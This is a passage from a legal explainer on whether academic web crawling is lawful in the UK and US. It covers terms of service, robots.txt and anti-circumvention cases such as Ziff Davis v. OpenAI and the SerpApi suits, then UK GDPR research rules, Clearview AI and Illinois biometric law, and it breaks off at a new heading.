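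Anthropic therefore repeated the argument in the state court. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports nearly two hours of argument on 12 August about whether to dismiss the claims. According to Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026), the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's point about its users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

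Thompson's order is easier to reconcile with Alsup's than it first appears. She applied the two-part test in section 301, while he asked whether the terms conflicted with the Act's purposes, but both allowed contract claims about how a scraper reaches a site. They differed on unjust enrichment. Thompson let Reddit's claim stand, though Alsup had rejected X's. A New York federal court reached the same result as Alsup on this point in Reddit's suit against four other defendants, including the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity. It dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims as preempted, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

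A well-advised platform will now base its claims on access, server load and privacy. A slow crawl of public pages is therefore safer than a fast one in contract law too, because the platform will find it hard to show that the crawl burdened its servers.

### *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*

X has also used its terms against researchers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, collected tweets with a free scraping tool and published reports on hate speech after Elon Musk bought the platform. Some advertisers paused their spending. X sued in 2023 for breach of its scraping ban, among other claims, and sought "at least tens of millions of dollars" for the lost advertising. It did not sue for defamation, and according to Fortune (2024), the judge observed that X had been careful not to challenge the truth of the reports.

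Breyer (2024) ended *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* on 25 March. He used a California statute that protects speech on public issues to strike out X's contract claim. Once a defendant shows that a claim targets such speech, the claimant must show that it will probably win, and X could not. Its lawyers had accepted that a loss must be foreseeable when the parties make their contract, but X had not alleged that the Center knew, or should have known, when it accepted the terms that scraping could cost the platform tens of millions of dollars. Breyer also refused to let X amend the claim.

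The advertisers left because of CCDH's reports, and CCDH could have published much the same reports after copying the tweets by hand. If X had sued for the price of the data, its claim would have been more ordinary, but for a far smaller sum.

X appealed. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* dates the Ninth Circuit's hearing to 30 September 2026 and describes the case as awaiting a decision. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information.

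The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, wants the court to go further and hold that using terms of service to shut down public-interest research violates public policy. A ruling based only on damages would protect researchers from ruinous claims over what they publish but leave the ban on scraping in place. It would also help the Boston partners less than Californian researchers, because the comparable statute in Massachusetts is narrower.

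### What a platform can recover

Damages for breach of contract compensate for loss, and an academic crawl seldom causes much. Judge Alsup noted that in California a breach that causes no damage does not support a claim. An English court would normally award a token sum in that case. A platform that sells its data could claim the licence fee the researcher did not pay, but in *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018) the UK Supreme Court limited awards based on a hypothetical licence fee to cases where the breach takes something like a property right from the claimant. A website owner with a database right could make that argument more easily than one without.

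A fixed damages clause is meant to avoid the problem by setting the sum in advance. In November 2024 X added to its terms a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views or collects more than a million posts in 24 hours. A researcher who scraped five million posts in one day would owe $75,000. Spreading the scraping evenly over ten days would avoid the charge but still breach the terms.

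English courts enforce a clause that fixes a sum for breach unless the sum is out of all proportion to the website's legitimate interest. The Supreme Court upheld an £85 parking charge on this basis in *ParkingEye*. X would cite the cost of its servers and the price of its data. The Leeds group could also argue in its defence that a charge for collecting posts in bulk restricts copying that section 29A allows. American courts broadly ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss. No court in either country appears to have ruled on X's clause. For American users, X's terms now also specify Texas law and Texas courts, which are not bound by the Californian decisions.

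An injunction, which is a court order to stop, may matter more than damages. English judges readily enforce a clear promise not to do something, even without proof of loss, so a website with a binding and enforceable ban on crawling has a good chance of getting an injunction. American judges usually require harm that money cannot repair. A settlement can go further than an injunction or damages. For example, hiQ agreed to delete its data and software after a court found that it had breached LinkedIn's terms.

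Few platforms that sued a university would recover enough to cover their legal costs. Closing the researcher's account and blocking her crawler is usually cheaper, and a platform can do both without going to court.

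## Robots.txt, log-ins and anti-bot measures

A website's operator can also restrict crawlers by technical means, without relying on a contract. The operator can use a robots.txt file to request that crawlers stay away, but the file doesn't block them. Other measures stop the server from sending them the pages. Both countries prohibit circumventing some of these measures, and a researcher can break that rule even when copyright law permits her copying.

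### How robots.txt works

A robots.txt file sits at the top level of a website. A newspaper's file might contain three lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2026/
```

The asterisk means that the rules apply to every crawler. The operator could instead name a single one, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. The second line is a request not to fetch anything in the archive folder, and the third makes an exception for articles from 2026. A crawler that follows the convention downloads this file first, checks each address on its list against the rules, and skips any that the operator has disallowed.

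Web servers do not enforce robots.txt. If a crawler requests a page that the file disallows, the server will normally send it, as it would to any reader. The 2022 internet standard for robots.txt states that the rules are "not a form of access authorization".

Robots.txt rules are also crude, because they identify crawlers by name and not by purpose. A newspaper that wants to keep out AI companies but not universities has to list each company's crawler. If it blocks all crawlers with an asterisk, it also excludes the Leeds group.

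### Barriers that a server enforces

Other measures do affect whether the page arrives. Their legal status in the US varies:

| Measure | What it does | Is it an access control under section 1201? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks crawlers not to fetch certain pages | No, according to *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* |
| Log-in | Sends pages only to people with an account | Very probably |
| Rate limit | Refuses further requests from a visitor who has made too many | Unclear, because it limits speed more than access |
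| CAPTCHA | Sets a test meant to tell people from programs | Probably, after *Reddit v. SerpApi* |
| Network-level bot blocking | Checks requests before they reach the site and refuses those that look automated | Probably, for the same reason |

Companies such as Cloudflare, which carry traffic for many websites, sell the last of these as a service. Blocking a single IP address is harder to classify, as it is under the CFAA. American trial courts have disagreed about whether using another person's valid password counts as circumvention, but it may break computer misuse law either way.

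### Section 1201: access controls and copy controls

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which Congress passed when film and music companies feared mass digital copying. It treats access controls and copy controls differently. An access control, such as a password on a newspaper archive, stops people from reaching a work. A copy control stops people from copying a work they can already reach, as when e-book software displays a book but disables printing.

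The section bans supplying tools to defeat either access controls or copy controls. But as Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains, it bans using such tools only against access controls. Someone who gets past a copy control may still infringe copyright by making the copy, but can argue fair use in the ordinary way.

Fair use may not be a defence to circumventing an access control. Section 1201 preserves fair use as a defence to copyright infringement, but circumvention is a separate wrong, which a person can commit before copying anything. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that decrypted DVDs, the Second Circuit refused to read the section as permitting circumvention for fair use.

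Other appeal courts have disagreed about whether circumvention must be connected to infringement to be unlawful. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit required a reasonable relationship between them, which would help a researcher whose copying was fair use. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), although it left open whether fair use might be a defence. The First Circuit does not seem to have chosen between these views, so the Boston partners cannot assume that a lawful analysis excuses the way they obtained the articles.

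A claimant can ask for $200 to $2,500 in damages for each act of circumvention, so 10,000 page requests would come to at least $2 million if a court counted every request separately. A nonprofit university can avoid damages if it proves that it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law, but that would be difficult after a warning letter.

Website owners and creators have further reasons to prefer section 1201 to an ordinary copyright claim. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention* (2026), they can sue the companies that supply scraping tools and may not need to have registered their works.

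Under the statute, a measure controls access if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A claimant must therefore show that the measure actually restricts access to a copyright work and that the owner permitted the measure.

### *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET and IGN, sued OpenAI for training its models on their articles. One of its claims was that OpenAI's crawler had circumvented an access control by ignoring the sites' robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein, a federal trial judge in New York, dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, he compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. He added that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention.

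Ziff Davis sought to add allegations that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had encouraged publishers to rely on the files before reconfiguring GPTBot to bypass them. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, refused to let it amend the complaint. On Ziff Davis's own account, the files work only if a crawler's maker chooses to obey them. A publisher may reasonably feel cheated when a company stops doing so, but the files are still requests and do not block access.

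Other parts of the case went ahead, including claims that OpenAI removed copyright information from articles, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025). Ziff Davis ordinarily has to wait until the whole case ends to appeal the robots.txt ruling.

Researchers should not read the decision as permission to ignore these files. In the UK, if the Leeds group has read a robots.txt file, that is some evidence that the group knew the owner objected, which is relevant to computer misuse. The file should not remove the group's right to copy under section 29A, though, because owners cannot opt out of that exception.

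### *Google v. SerpApi*

SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, automatically collects Google's search results and sells them. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, which sends a test to browsers it does not recognise. An ordinary user's browser completes the test without the user noticing, but most automated systems fail it and get no results. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, alleging that it had circumvented SearchGuard.

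Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026 for two reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. First, Google had described its results as compilations of public information that only sometimes came with copyright material, such as a licensed image in an information box. SearchGuard did not protect a copyright work on pages without such material, and Google could not bring that claim again. Second, Google had not described the terms of its licences for the images on other pages, so it had not shown that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard.

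The judge rejected several arguments that a researcher might have used. She held that Google could sue without owning the images, and that disguising automated searches as human ones could count as circumvention. According to Search Engine Journal, she also held that an access control need not be aimed narrowly at copyright material.

Google filed a narrower complaint on 10 August, and the judge dismissed that too on 9 November. Google had named four sources of permission, including its licence from Reddit and its own privacy policy, and she found none of them adequate, as Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports. She accepted that permission need not be a written contract, but Google still had to give facts showing that the owners had agreed.

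The judge has not ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful, as Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. The judge gave Google until 30 November to try a third time, and would dismiss the case permanently if it did not. In early December it was unclear whether Google had filed anything.

### *Reddit v. SerpApi* and Perplexity

Reddit did better with a claim about the same barrier. It alleged that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to take extracts of Reddit posts from Google's results and feed them to its AI search engine. Later in July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the circumvention claims proceed.

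The judge rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard could not control access to text that any human visitor can read. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge compared SearchGuard to a facial recognition system that opens a door for residents but not for other visitors. On this reasoning, a page can be open to people but closed to crawlers, which limits the value of the reasoning about gates in *hiQ*. A researcher who gets past a bot block on a public page might therefore have a good defence to a CFAA claim but a weak one to a section 1201 claim.

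Reddit also had better evidence than Google on copyright and permission. The judge thought some of the extracts were probably creative enough for copyright, because the rule against protecting short phrases applies to names and slogans, not passages of several sentences. Reddit relied on the rights its users grant it and on its contract with Google, which restricted how Google could use the posts and required protection against unauthorised access. The judge did not require each owner to have approved SearchGuard by name.

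The terms of those agreements explain much, but perhaps not all, of the difference from Google's July defeat. By November Gonzalez Rogers had seen Google's account of its Reddit licence and still found that it did not show the owners' permission. Reddit could also cite its agreement with its users, who own the copyright in most posts, but the two judges may still disagree about how direct the permission must be.

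The judge held that Perplexity could be directly liable for circumvention even though it paid another business to supply the technology, because Perplexity allegedly ran the searches itself and decided what the tool should fetch. A university that hires a scraping company could face a similar claim.

The judge dismissed a separate claim about tools that defeat copy controls because SearchGuard restricts who receives the text but not what they do with it afterwards.

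A newspaper that blocks crawlers from its own articles would avoid both problems that defeated Google, because it usually owns the articles or has the owners' permission, and it chose the block itself. If the Boston partners' crawler meets such a block on one of their 300 news sites, they should assume that section 1201 may apply.

### The YouTube cases

YouTube lets anyone watch most videos but uses technical protections to hinder downloading. Judges have therefore had to consider whether those protections are access controls, which people may not circumvent, or only copy controls, which they may.

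Ted Entertainment, the company behind the h3h3 Productions channel, and two producers of golf videos sued several AI developers for allegedly scraping YouTube to train video generators. In its complaint against Snap, Ted Entertainment (2026) said it relied on section 1201 because most YouTube videos have no copyright registration, which a circumvention claim does not require.

In August 2026 Judge André Birotte, in the Central District of California, ruled that Snap must face the creators' claims, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). In October another Californian judge refused to dismiss the suit against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which the creators had amended once, in April. She found it plausible that ByteDance had harmed the creators and had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers'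 AI Video Copyright Suit*.

Other judges have accepted similar claims. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two YouTube creators, a magistrate judge in California found that one of the site's protections was an access control even though the public could watch the videos for free. People who download clips for commentary may therefore be liable, according to Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA*, although commentary is a classic example of fair use. A media scholar who downloads political videos to study their language faces the same risk.

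In April 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony Music proceed with a circumvention claim against Udio, an AI music generator. Udio had argued that YouTube's system only controls copying. The judge told the parties they could return to him once the Second Circuit decided *Yout*, a pending case on the same issue (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio's motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention claim*, 2026). A ruling that the system is only a copy control would defeat such claims in New York but would not bind the judges in California who are hearing the creators' suits.

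In these cases, the creators own the works and say they rely on YouTube to protect them, so they do not face Google's difficulty over permission. But the judges in the Reddit, Snap and ByteDance cases ruled only on allegations, which the defendants can still disprove. A company that loses a motion to dismiss usually cannot appeal immediately, so appeal courts may not review these decisions for years.

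### The US exemptions for text and data mining

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumventing access controls. The Librarian approved two exemptions for text and data mining in 2021, then renewed and widened them in October 2024. One covers films sold on DVD, on Blu-ray or as digital downloads. The other covers written works distributed electronically, such as e-books, but not computer programs, or collections compiled specifically for mining.

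The exemptions cover only researchers at accredited nonprofit colleges and universities, and students and technical staff working under their direction. Independent research institutes and charities cannot use them. The university must own a lawfully acquired copy of each work or hold a licence with no time limit on access. Researchers may read or watch the works only to verify their findings.

The university must also keep the corpus secure, using either standards agreed with copyright owners or the measures that protect its own most confidential information. If it uses its own measures, it must describe them to an owner who reasonably asks. Before 2024, outside researchers could use the corpus only to collaborate on the research or replicate it. Now researchers at other nonprofit universities may use it for their own studies, through a secure connection. This is more generous than section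 29A, which bans transferring copies.

A scholar can use these exemptions to analyse 5,000 novels that her library bought as e-books, but they do little for a web crawl. They require the university to own a copy of the work or have a permanent licence to it. When the Boston partners' crawler meets a bot block, their university does not own a copy of the article behind it and rarely has a permanent licence to read it. A newspaper subscription renewed each year does not qualify. The exemptions also exclude photographs, recorded music and streaming-only films. They do not cover supplying tools, so a researcher cannot rely on them to publish circumvention software for colleagues elsewhere.

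In the 2024 round, the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption for people who test AI systems for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office thought that many of the obstacles they described, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control over their own services and not from section 1201. An exemption for web crawling would likewise not require a website to reopen an account or serve a page.

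The present exemptions expire in October 2027 unless the Librarian renews them. In the last round, the deadline for new proposals fell more than a year before the decision. On the same timetable, a proposal to cover ordinary web pages from 2027 would be due by the summer of 2026.

### The UK ban on circumvention

Under section 296ZA of the CDPA, a copyright owner can sue anyone who circumvents an effective technological measure on a work, if that person knew or had reasonable grounds to know that they were doing so. Computer programs have separate rules. The section has an exception for research into cryptography but none for text and data mining. The Leeds group could therefore be entitled to copy an article under section 29A and still be liable for circumventing the measure that protects it.

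Unlike US law, UK law bans circumventing copy controls as well as access controls. A measure counts as effective only if it achieves the protection its owner intended. A log-in normally would, but a robots.txt file almost certainly does not.

It is less certain that bot blocks meet the UK definition, which covers measures designed to prevent acts that copyright restricts, such as copying. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), a case about games consoles, the EU's Court of Justice also required the protection to be proportionate. If a publisher installed a block only to reduce its server costs, the Leeds group could argue that it did not protect copyright at all. The publisher would answer that a crawler has to copy a page to collect it. No UK court seems to have decided the point.

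### Complaints under section 296ZE

Since 2003, UK law has offered a formal remedy when a technical barrier blocks something that a copyright exception allows. Under section 296ZE, a person who already has lawful access to the work can send a notice of complaint to the Secretary of State. The acts covered include copying under section 29A. If no voluntary arrangement already solves the problem, the Secretary of State may direct the copyright owner to give the complainant a way to carry out the act. The complainant can sue an owner who disobeys.

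The remedy does not apply to works that the owner supplies online "on agreed contractual terms" to people who choose when and where to view them. This describes most newspaper subscriptions and journal databases. Despite the contract override rule, the publisher of such a database can install software that prevents mining, and the Leeds group has no right to complain.

The exclusion may not cover an open website that only posts its terms. If readers never agreed to those terms, the works are not available on agreed terms, and the Leeds group could complain about a bot block. The publisher might reply that the group has no lawful access through a crawler, or that its researchers can read the pages in a browser, although they could not analyse half a million articles that way.

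No researcher seems to have obtained a direction under section 296ZE for text and data mining, and in practice universities negotiate access. The London School of Economics' *Text and data mining (TDM) guidance* says researchers should not try to circumvent technical restrictions. To mine a library database, they should contact the library, which will make arrangements with the publisher. For an open website, researchers have to write to the operator themselves and ask it to let their crawler through.

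## Personal data in crawled pages

A newspaper can give the Leeds group's crawler access to its site and license every article, but it cannot waive the data protection rights of the people named in them. Data protection law applies whether or not copyright law permits the copying.

### Why a public post is still personal data

The UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit, covers personal data, which means information about a living person who can be identified from it, alone or together with other information. This includes information that is already public. A post under a real name is personal data, and so is a journalist's byline or a photograph of a stranger's face. A post under an invented username can be too, if the account's other posts mention a street and an employer. Saving any of these counts as processing.

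The Upper Tribunal proceeded on that basis in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), which concerned images of faces that Clearview's crawlers had collected from the open web.

### Lawful basis and sensitive data

Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, and none is specific to research. In draft guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, expects researchers to rely on either "public task" or "legitimate interests" (ICO's *How do the RAS provisions affect the principles and grounds for processing?*). A university whose legal functions include research will normally choose public task. A charity will usually need legitimate interests, which means weighing its reasons for the study against the interests of the people in the data. Consent is impractical for a crawl of 300 news sites because researchers would have to ask everyone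 who appears on them.

People can normally object to the use of their personal data in research for reasons specific to their situation, but not if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. The ICO's *What are the exemptions for research?* (2026) tells researchers who rely on this exception to say so in their privacy notice.

Information in certain "special categories" needs a second justification. These categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, and articles about migration contain a lot of such information. One condition that provides this justification covers information that a person has "manifestly made public". It covers a councillor's post about her own party, but not a reporter's mention of a refugee's religion, because the refugee did not publish it. The research condition can cover both if the research is in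 the public interest and the university has safeguards in place. It also covers information about criminal offences, which a crawl of news sites will certainly collect.

### Telling people about the crawl

An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, known as a controller, must normally tell people that it holds information about them, even if it got the information from somebody else. The Leeds group would have to notify every journalist, commenter and passer-by in its corpus, but it has no contact details for most of them.

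Researchers don't have to notify the people whose personal data they collect if doing so would be impossible or involve disproportionate effort. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whether the effort is disproportionate depends on factors including the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. A crawl of half a million articles should qualify easily, but a study of 40 named bloggers who each list an email address on their site probably would not. A separate exception applies if giving notice would seriously impair the study, for example because people would change the behaviour under observation.

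In return, the university must protect people's rights in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have sent them. The Act makes publication compulsory, although the ICO's draft says only that researchers "should" do it. A page on the project's website can explain what the group collects, why, how long it keeps the data and how to complain. The ICO also expects a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how the project will reduce them.

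The disproportionate-effort exception is narrower when researchers collect data directly from participants. Brown and colleagues describe studies in which volunteers install a browser plug-in that sends their web activity to the research team. The team must inform those volunteers at the start, however many there are, but may still be able to rely on the exception for other people whose posts the plug-in captures.

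### Minimisation, retention and requests from individuals

*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) adds a chapter to the UK GDPR that sets out the safeguards for research. Researchers may collect personal data and convert it into a form that does not identify anyone. They may do anything else with it only if the research could not otherwise achieve its purpose. So the crawler can save whole pages, but the group must then consider whether its analysis needs the names in them.

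A research group usually does not need the names of people who comment on articles. It could pseudonymise the comments by replacing each username with a code and keeping the key separately. The coded comments are still personal data. Anyone who searches online for a distinctive sentence may find its author, so publishing word counts is much safer than publishing quotations.

Removing bylines conflicts with copyright law, because section 29A requires a sufficient acknowledgement with each copy. The best compromise is probably to store bylines and article addresses in a separate file linked to the texts, and to restrict access to the people who need it. Researchers can probably leave commenters unacknowledged.

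These provisions do not cover research that is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. They also do not cover research used to make decisions about particular people in the data, unless it is approved medical research. A project that identifies abusive accounts so that a platform can suspend them would therefore not be covered, even if a university did it for free.

The ICO accepts that a university may keep personal data indefinitely if it uses the data solely for research, archiving or statistics and has appropriate safeguards. Copyright law is less clear about permanent archives, so complying with data protection law may not be enough for a group that wants to keep its full texts for decades.

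People can ask the university for a copy of their data or ask it to delete the data. The university can refuse deletion if deleting the data would seriously impair the research, but the ICO says controllers must decide case by case. Deleting one person's comments from a corpus of half a million articles would rarely affect the results, so the university would often have to delete them. To refuse someone a copy, the university must meet the same test and have anonymised its published results.

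That condition is awkward for a study that names politicians who spread false claims. Such a project might instead use the Data Protection Act 2018's exemption for academic publication. It applies where the university reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest and that complying with the data protection duty in question would be incompatible with the academic purpose.

Sending the corpus from Leeds to Boston also counts as an international transfer. The UK's simplified arrangement for transfers to the US covers only organisations certified under a US scheme, which most nonprofit universities cannot join. The two universities would normally need a contract with approved terms and a risk assessment. Running Boston's code in Leeds and sending back only anonymous results avoids both this problem and the copyright one.

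### What the 2025 Act changed

Before the 2025 Act, researchers were already exempt from several of data subjects' rights if they adopted safeguards. The Act rewrote those safeguards, replacing Article 89 of the UK GDPR, and added a statutory definition of scientific research. Previously, UEA's law school notes, only an explanatory recital had described the term.

The Act also clarified that reusing personal data for research that meets the safeguards automatically counts as compatible with the purpose for which the controller first collected the data. If the Leeds group later uses its migration corpus to study how newspapers portray doctors, it does not have to argue that the two subjects are related, but it still needs a lawful basis for the new study.

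This does not apply if the original lawful basis was consent. A university that collected volunteers' browsing histories with their consent must usually ask for consent again before starting a new project. The Act reduces this burden by letting people consent to an area of research when researchers cannot yet specify every purpose, provided this meets the field's ethical standards.

Researchers who collected data directly from people for one purpose and later want to reuse it for research also no longer have to notify everyone of the new purpose if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. They must still publish the information.

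All these provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A duty to have a complaints procedure was due to follow on 19 June, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). The ICO now says all the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

The guidance is less settled. The ICO consulted on its new research guidance until 5 May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. A second consultation, on anonymising and pseudonymising research data, ran from August to 19 October (A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026)). The ICO's older page, *What are the research provisions?*, still cites the repealed Article 89, and university templates based on it may contain the same mistake.

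### Scientific research can be commercial

Under the Act, research counts as scientific if it "can reasonably be described as scientific", regardless of who funds it or whether it is commercial. Section 29A excuses copying only for non-commercial research, so a commercial project can meet the Act's definition and still not qualify for the copying exception.

The ICO's *What is research related processing?* (2026) proposes four criteria for identifying research. The work should aim to improve knowledge in its field, use a recognised scientific method, tackle a problem whose answer is not obvious to experts, and produce knowledge that others could use. Work in the humanities and social sciences can qualify. Researchers need not publish their findings, and the ICO counts a patent application as evidence that others could use the knowledge.

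| Project | Is the purpose acceptable under section 29A? | Can it use the UK GDPR research provisions? |
|---|---|---|
| University studies how newspapers portray migrants, with public funding | Yes | Yes, with safeguards |
| Company studies why its face-matching product makes more mistakes for some groups | Almost certainly not | Yes, under the ICO's draft |
| Company makes routine adjustments to an existing model for a client | No | Probably not |
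| University flags individual users for a platform to suspend, without charge | Possibly | No |

The second row comes from an example in the draft. The ICO would regard the company's work as scientific research even though the company uses the results to improve its own product. If the company had scraped photographs for this study, it might comply with data protection law and still infringe the photographers' copyright.

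The wide definition gives companies only some of what universities have. The use of special-category data must still be in the public interest, and a public health study counts as scientific research only if it is in the public interest.

### The ICO on scraping for generative AI

In 2024 the ICO held five consultations on generative AI, the first on the lawful basis for scraping training data. It initially suggested that developers could rely on legitimate interests if they had a legitimate purpose, needed the data for it, and did not override people's interests. The law firm Cooley describes this position as "seemingly highly permissive".

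The ICO took a stricter position that December in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*. It still saw legitimate interests as the only lawful basis available for current scraping practices, but it no longer assumed that developers need to scrape. A developer must explain why it cannot use another source, such as data that a publisher collected openly and licensed. The ICO also regards scraping as high-risk because people are unaware of it, and it expects developers who say little about their data to struggle to show that their interests prevail over those of the people whose data they scrape.

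Developers often argue that they cannot answer individual requests because they cannot identify people in a training corpus. The ICO requires them to demonstrate this, and to let people supply extra information that would make identification possible.

The consultations were mainly about commercial developers, and a university relying on public task does not have to apply the legitimate-interests test. But it must still show that it needs the data and be open about its use, so the ICO's concerns are relevant to any academic group that trains a language model on scraped posts. They are much less relevant to a classifier that labels newspaper articles. If a model can reproduce a named person's post, releasing the model may also disclose personal data.

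### Clearview AI and scraped faces

Clearview's software turns each face it scrapes into a set of measurements, which it stores in a database of tens of billions of images. A police force can upload a photograph and receive similar faces and related information. In May 2022 the ICO fined the company £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal held that the ICO had no jurisdiction because the company served only foreign law enforcement and government agencies.

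The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. The UK GDPR can apply to an organisation abroad if its processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The judges held that monitoring can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that somebody can later use it to profile people, even if no person is watching them. The law can also apply to an organisation whose processing is related to monitoring by someone else, such as a customer.

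Building a searchable dataset of British users, with their posts grouped by person and scored for political opinion, could count as monitoring, though counting words in British newspapers does not seem to. This matters to the Boston partners because storing such a dataset in Massachusetts would not necessarily put it outside the ICO's jurisdiction.

The tribunal sent the question of whether Clearview's scraping was lawful back to the lower tribunal, and in December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal on jurisdiction, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Crane announced that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in October 2026, but the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

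### Privacy law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Federal laws cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records held by hospitals and insurers, students' education records, and information that online services collect from young children. They rarely apply to a crawl of newspapers.

About 20 states have broader privacy laws, but these usually exclude publicly available information. California's law, for example, generally excludes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the public. It also applies mainly to for-profit businesses above a certain size. Many other states, but not all, exempt nonprofits or universities. The Leeds group's Boston partners may therefore have no duties under US privacy statutes for a post, even when the Leeds group has many.

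These exclusions have limits. California does not treat biometric information as publicly available if a business collected it without the person's knowledge. Brown and colleagues also warn American researchers that the location of the people in the data can matter.

### The Common Rule

American academics are more likely to encounter privacy rules through ethics review. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations on research with human subjects, applies to studies funded by the agencies that have adopted it, and many universities apply similar standards to their other research.

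Under the Common Rule, a researcher who has no contact with people is studying human subjects only if she uses "identifiable private information". Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording their behaviour, or that information they supplied would stay confidential, as with a medical record. An open blog is not normally private in this sense, so a study of blogs often needs no review. A members-only support group for people with an illness is harder to classify, even if anyone can join.

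The Common Rule also exempts some secondary research on identifiable private information, including where the information is publicly available. A separate exemption applies if the researcher records the data so that nobody can readily identify the people in it, does not contact them, and does not try to re-identify them.

Unlike the Common Rule, the UK GDPR covers public information as well as private. The Common Rule's approach works well for a single post but less well for a large crawl, which can combine thousands of one person's harmless remarks and reveal something that person never meant to publish. University ethics committees largely decide for themselves how to deal with this.

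### Illinois and research face datasets

The main American exception to this lenient treatment is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A private organisation must inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the breach was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, without proving financial loss. The Act excludes photographs, but several courts have held that it covers facial measurements extracted from them.

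In 2019 IBM released a dataset called Diversity in Faces to researchers. It contained about a million photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, with measurements of people's features, and IBM intended it to help make face recognition more accurate for different groups. Two Illinois residents whose pictures were in it, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and companies that had downloaded the dataset, including Microsoft and Amazon. In 2020 a federal judge in Chicago largely refused to dismiss the case against IBM.

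Microsoft and Amazon won in 2022 because a federal judge in Seattle held that the Illinois Act did not apply to downloads and evaluation that took place mainly in other states. That reasoning would help the Boston partners if they downloaded a face dataset in Massachusetts, but it does not exempt research from the Act.

Universities in Illinois have other defences. The Act exempts state and local government bodies, so public universities should be protected. It also exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law, and federal judges have applied this exemption to private universities, including Northwestern and DePaul, because they lend money to students. A nonprofit research institute that makes no loans can use neither exemption.

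Clearview faces claims under the same Act. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out a settlement covering people across the country whose public photographs the company had collected. It held that a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed to the deal before the trial judge approved its "meager" benefits (Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*). The court was reviewing the settlement's fairness and did not decide whether scraping faces from public photographs breaks Illinois law.

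## How researchers and universities decide whether to crawl

Researchers can rarely be certain in advance that a crawl is lawful, so they have to decide how much risk to accept. They may consult an ethics board, a librarian and the university's lawyers, but each considers only part of the project.

Published advice on the law and ethics of web scraping used to be scarce. Krotov, Johnson and Silva (2020), in *Tutorial*, searched five databases for papers with "web scraping" or "data scraping" in the title. Of the 147 they found, 140 were technical and only seven dealt with law or ethics. This overstates the imbalance, since 103 of the papers came from a single engineering database, but it fits their complaint that researchers learn how to scrape before asking whether they should.

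### What social media terms forbid

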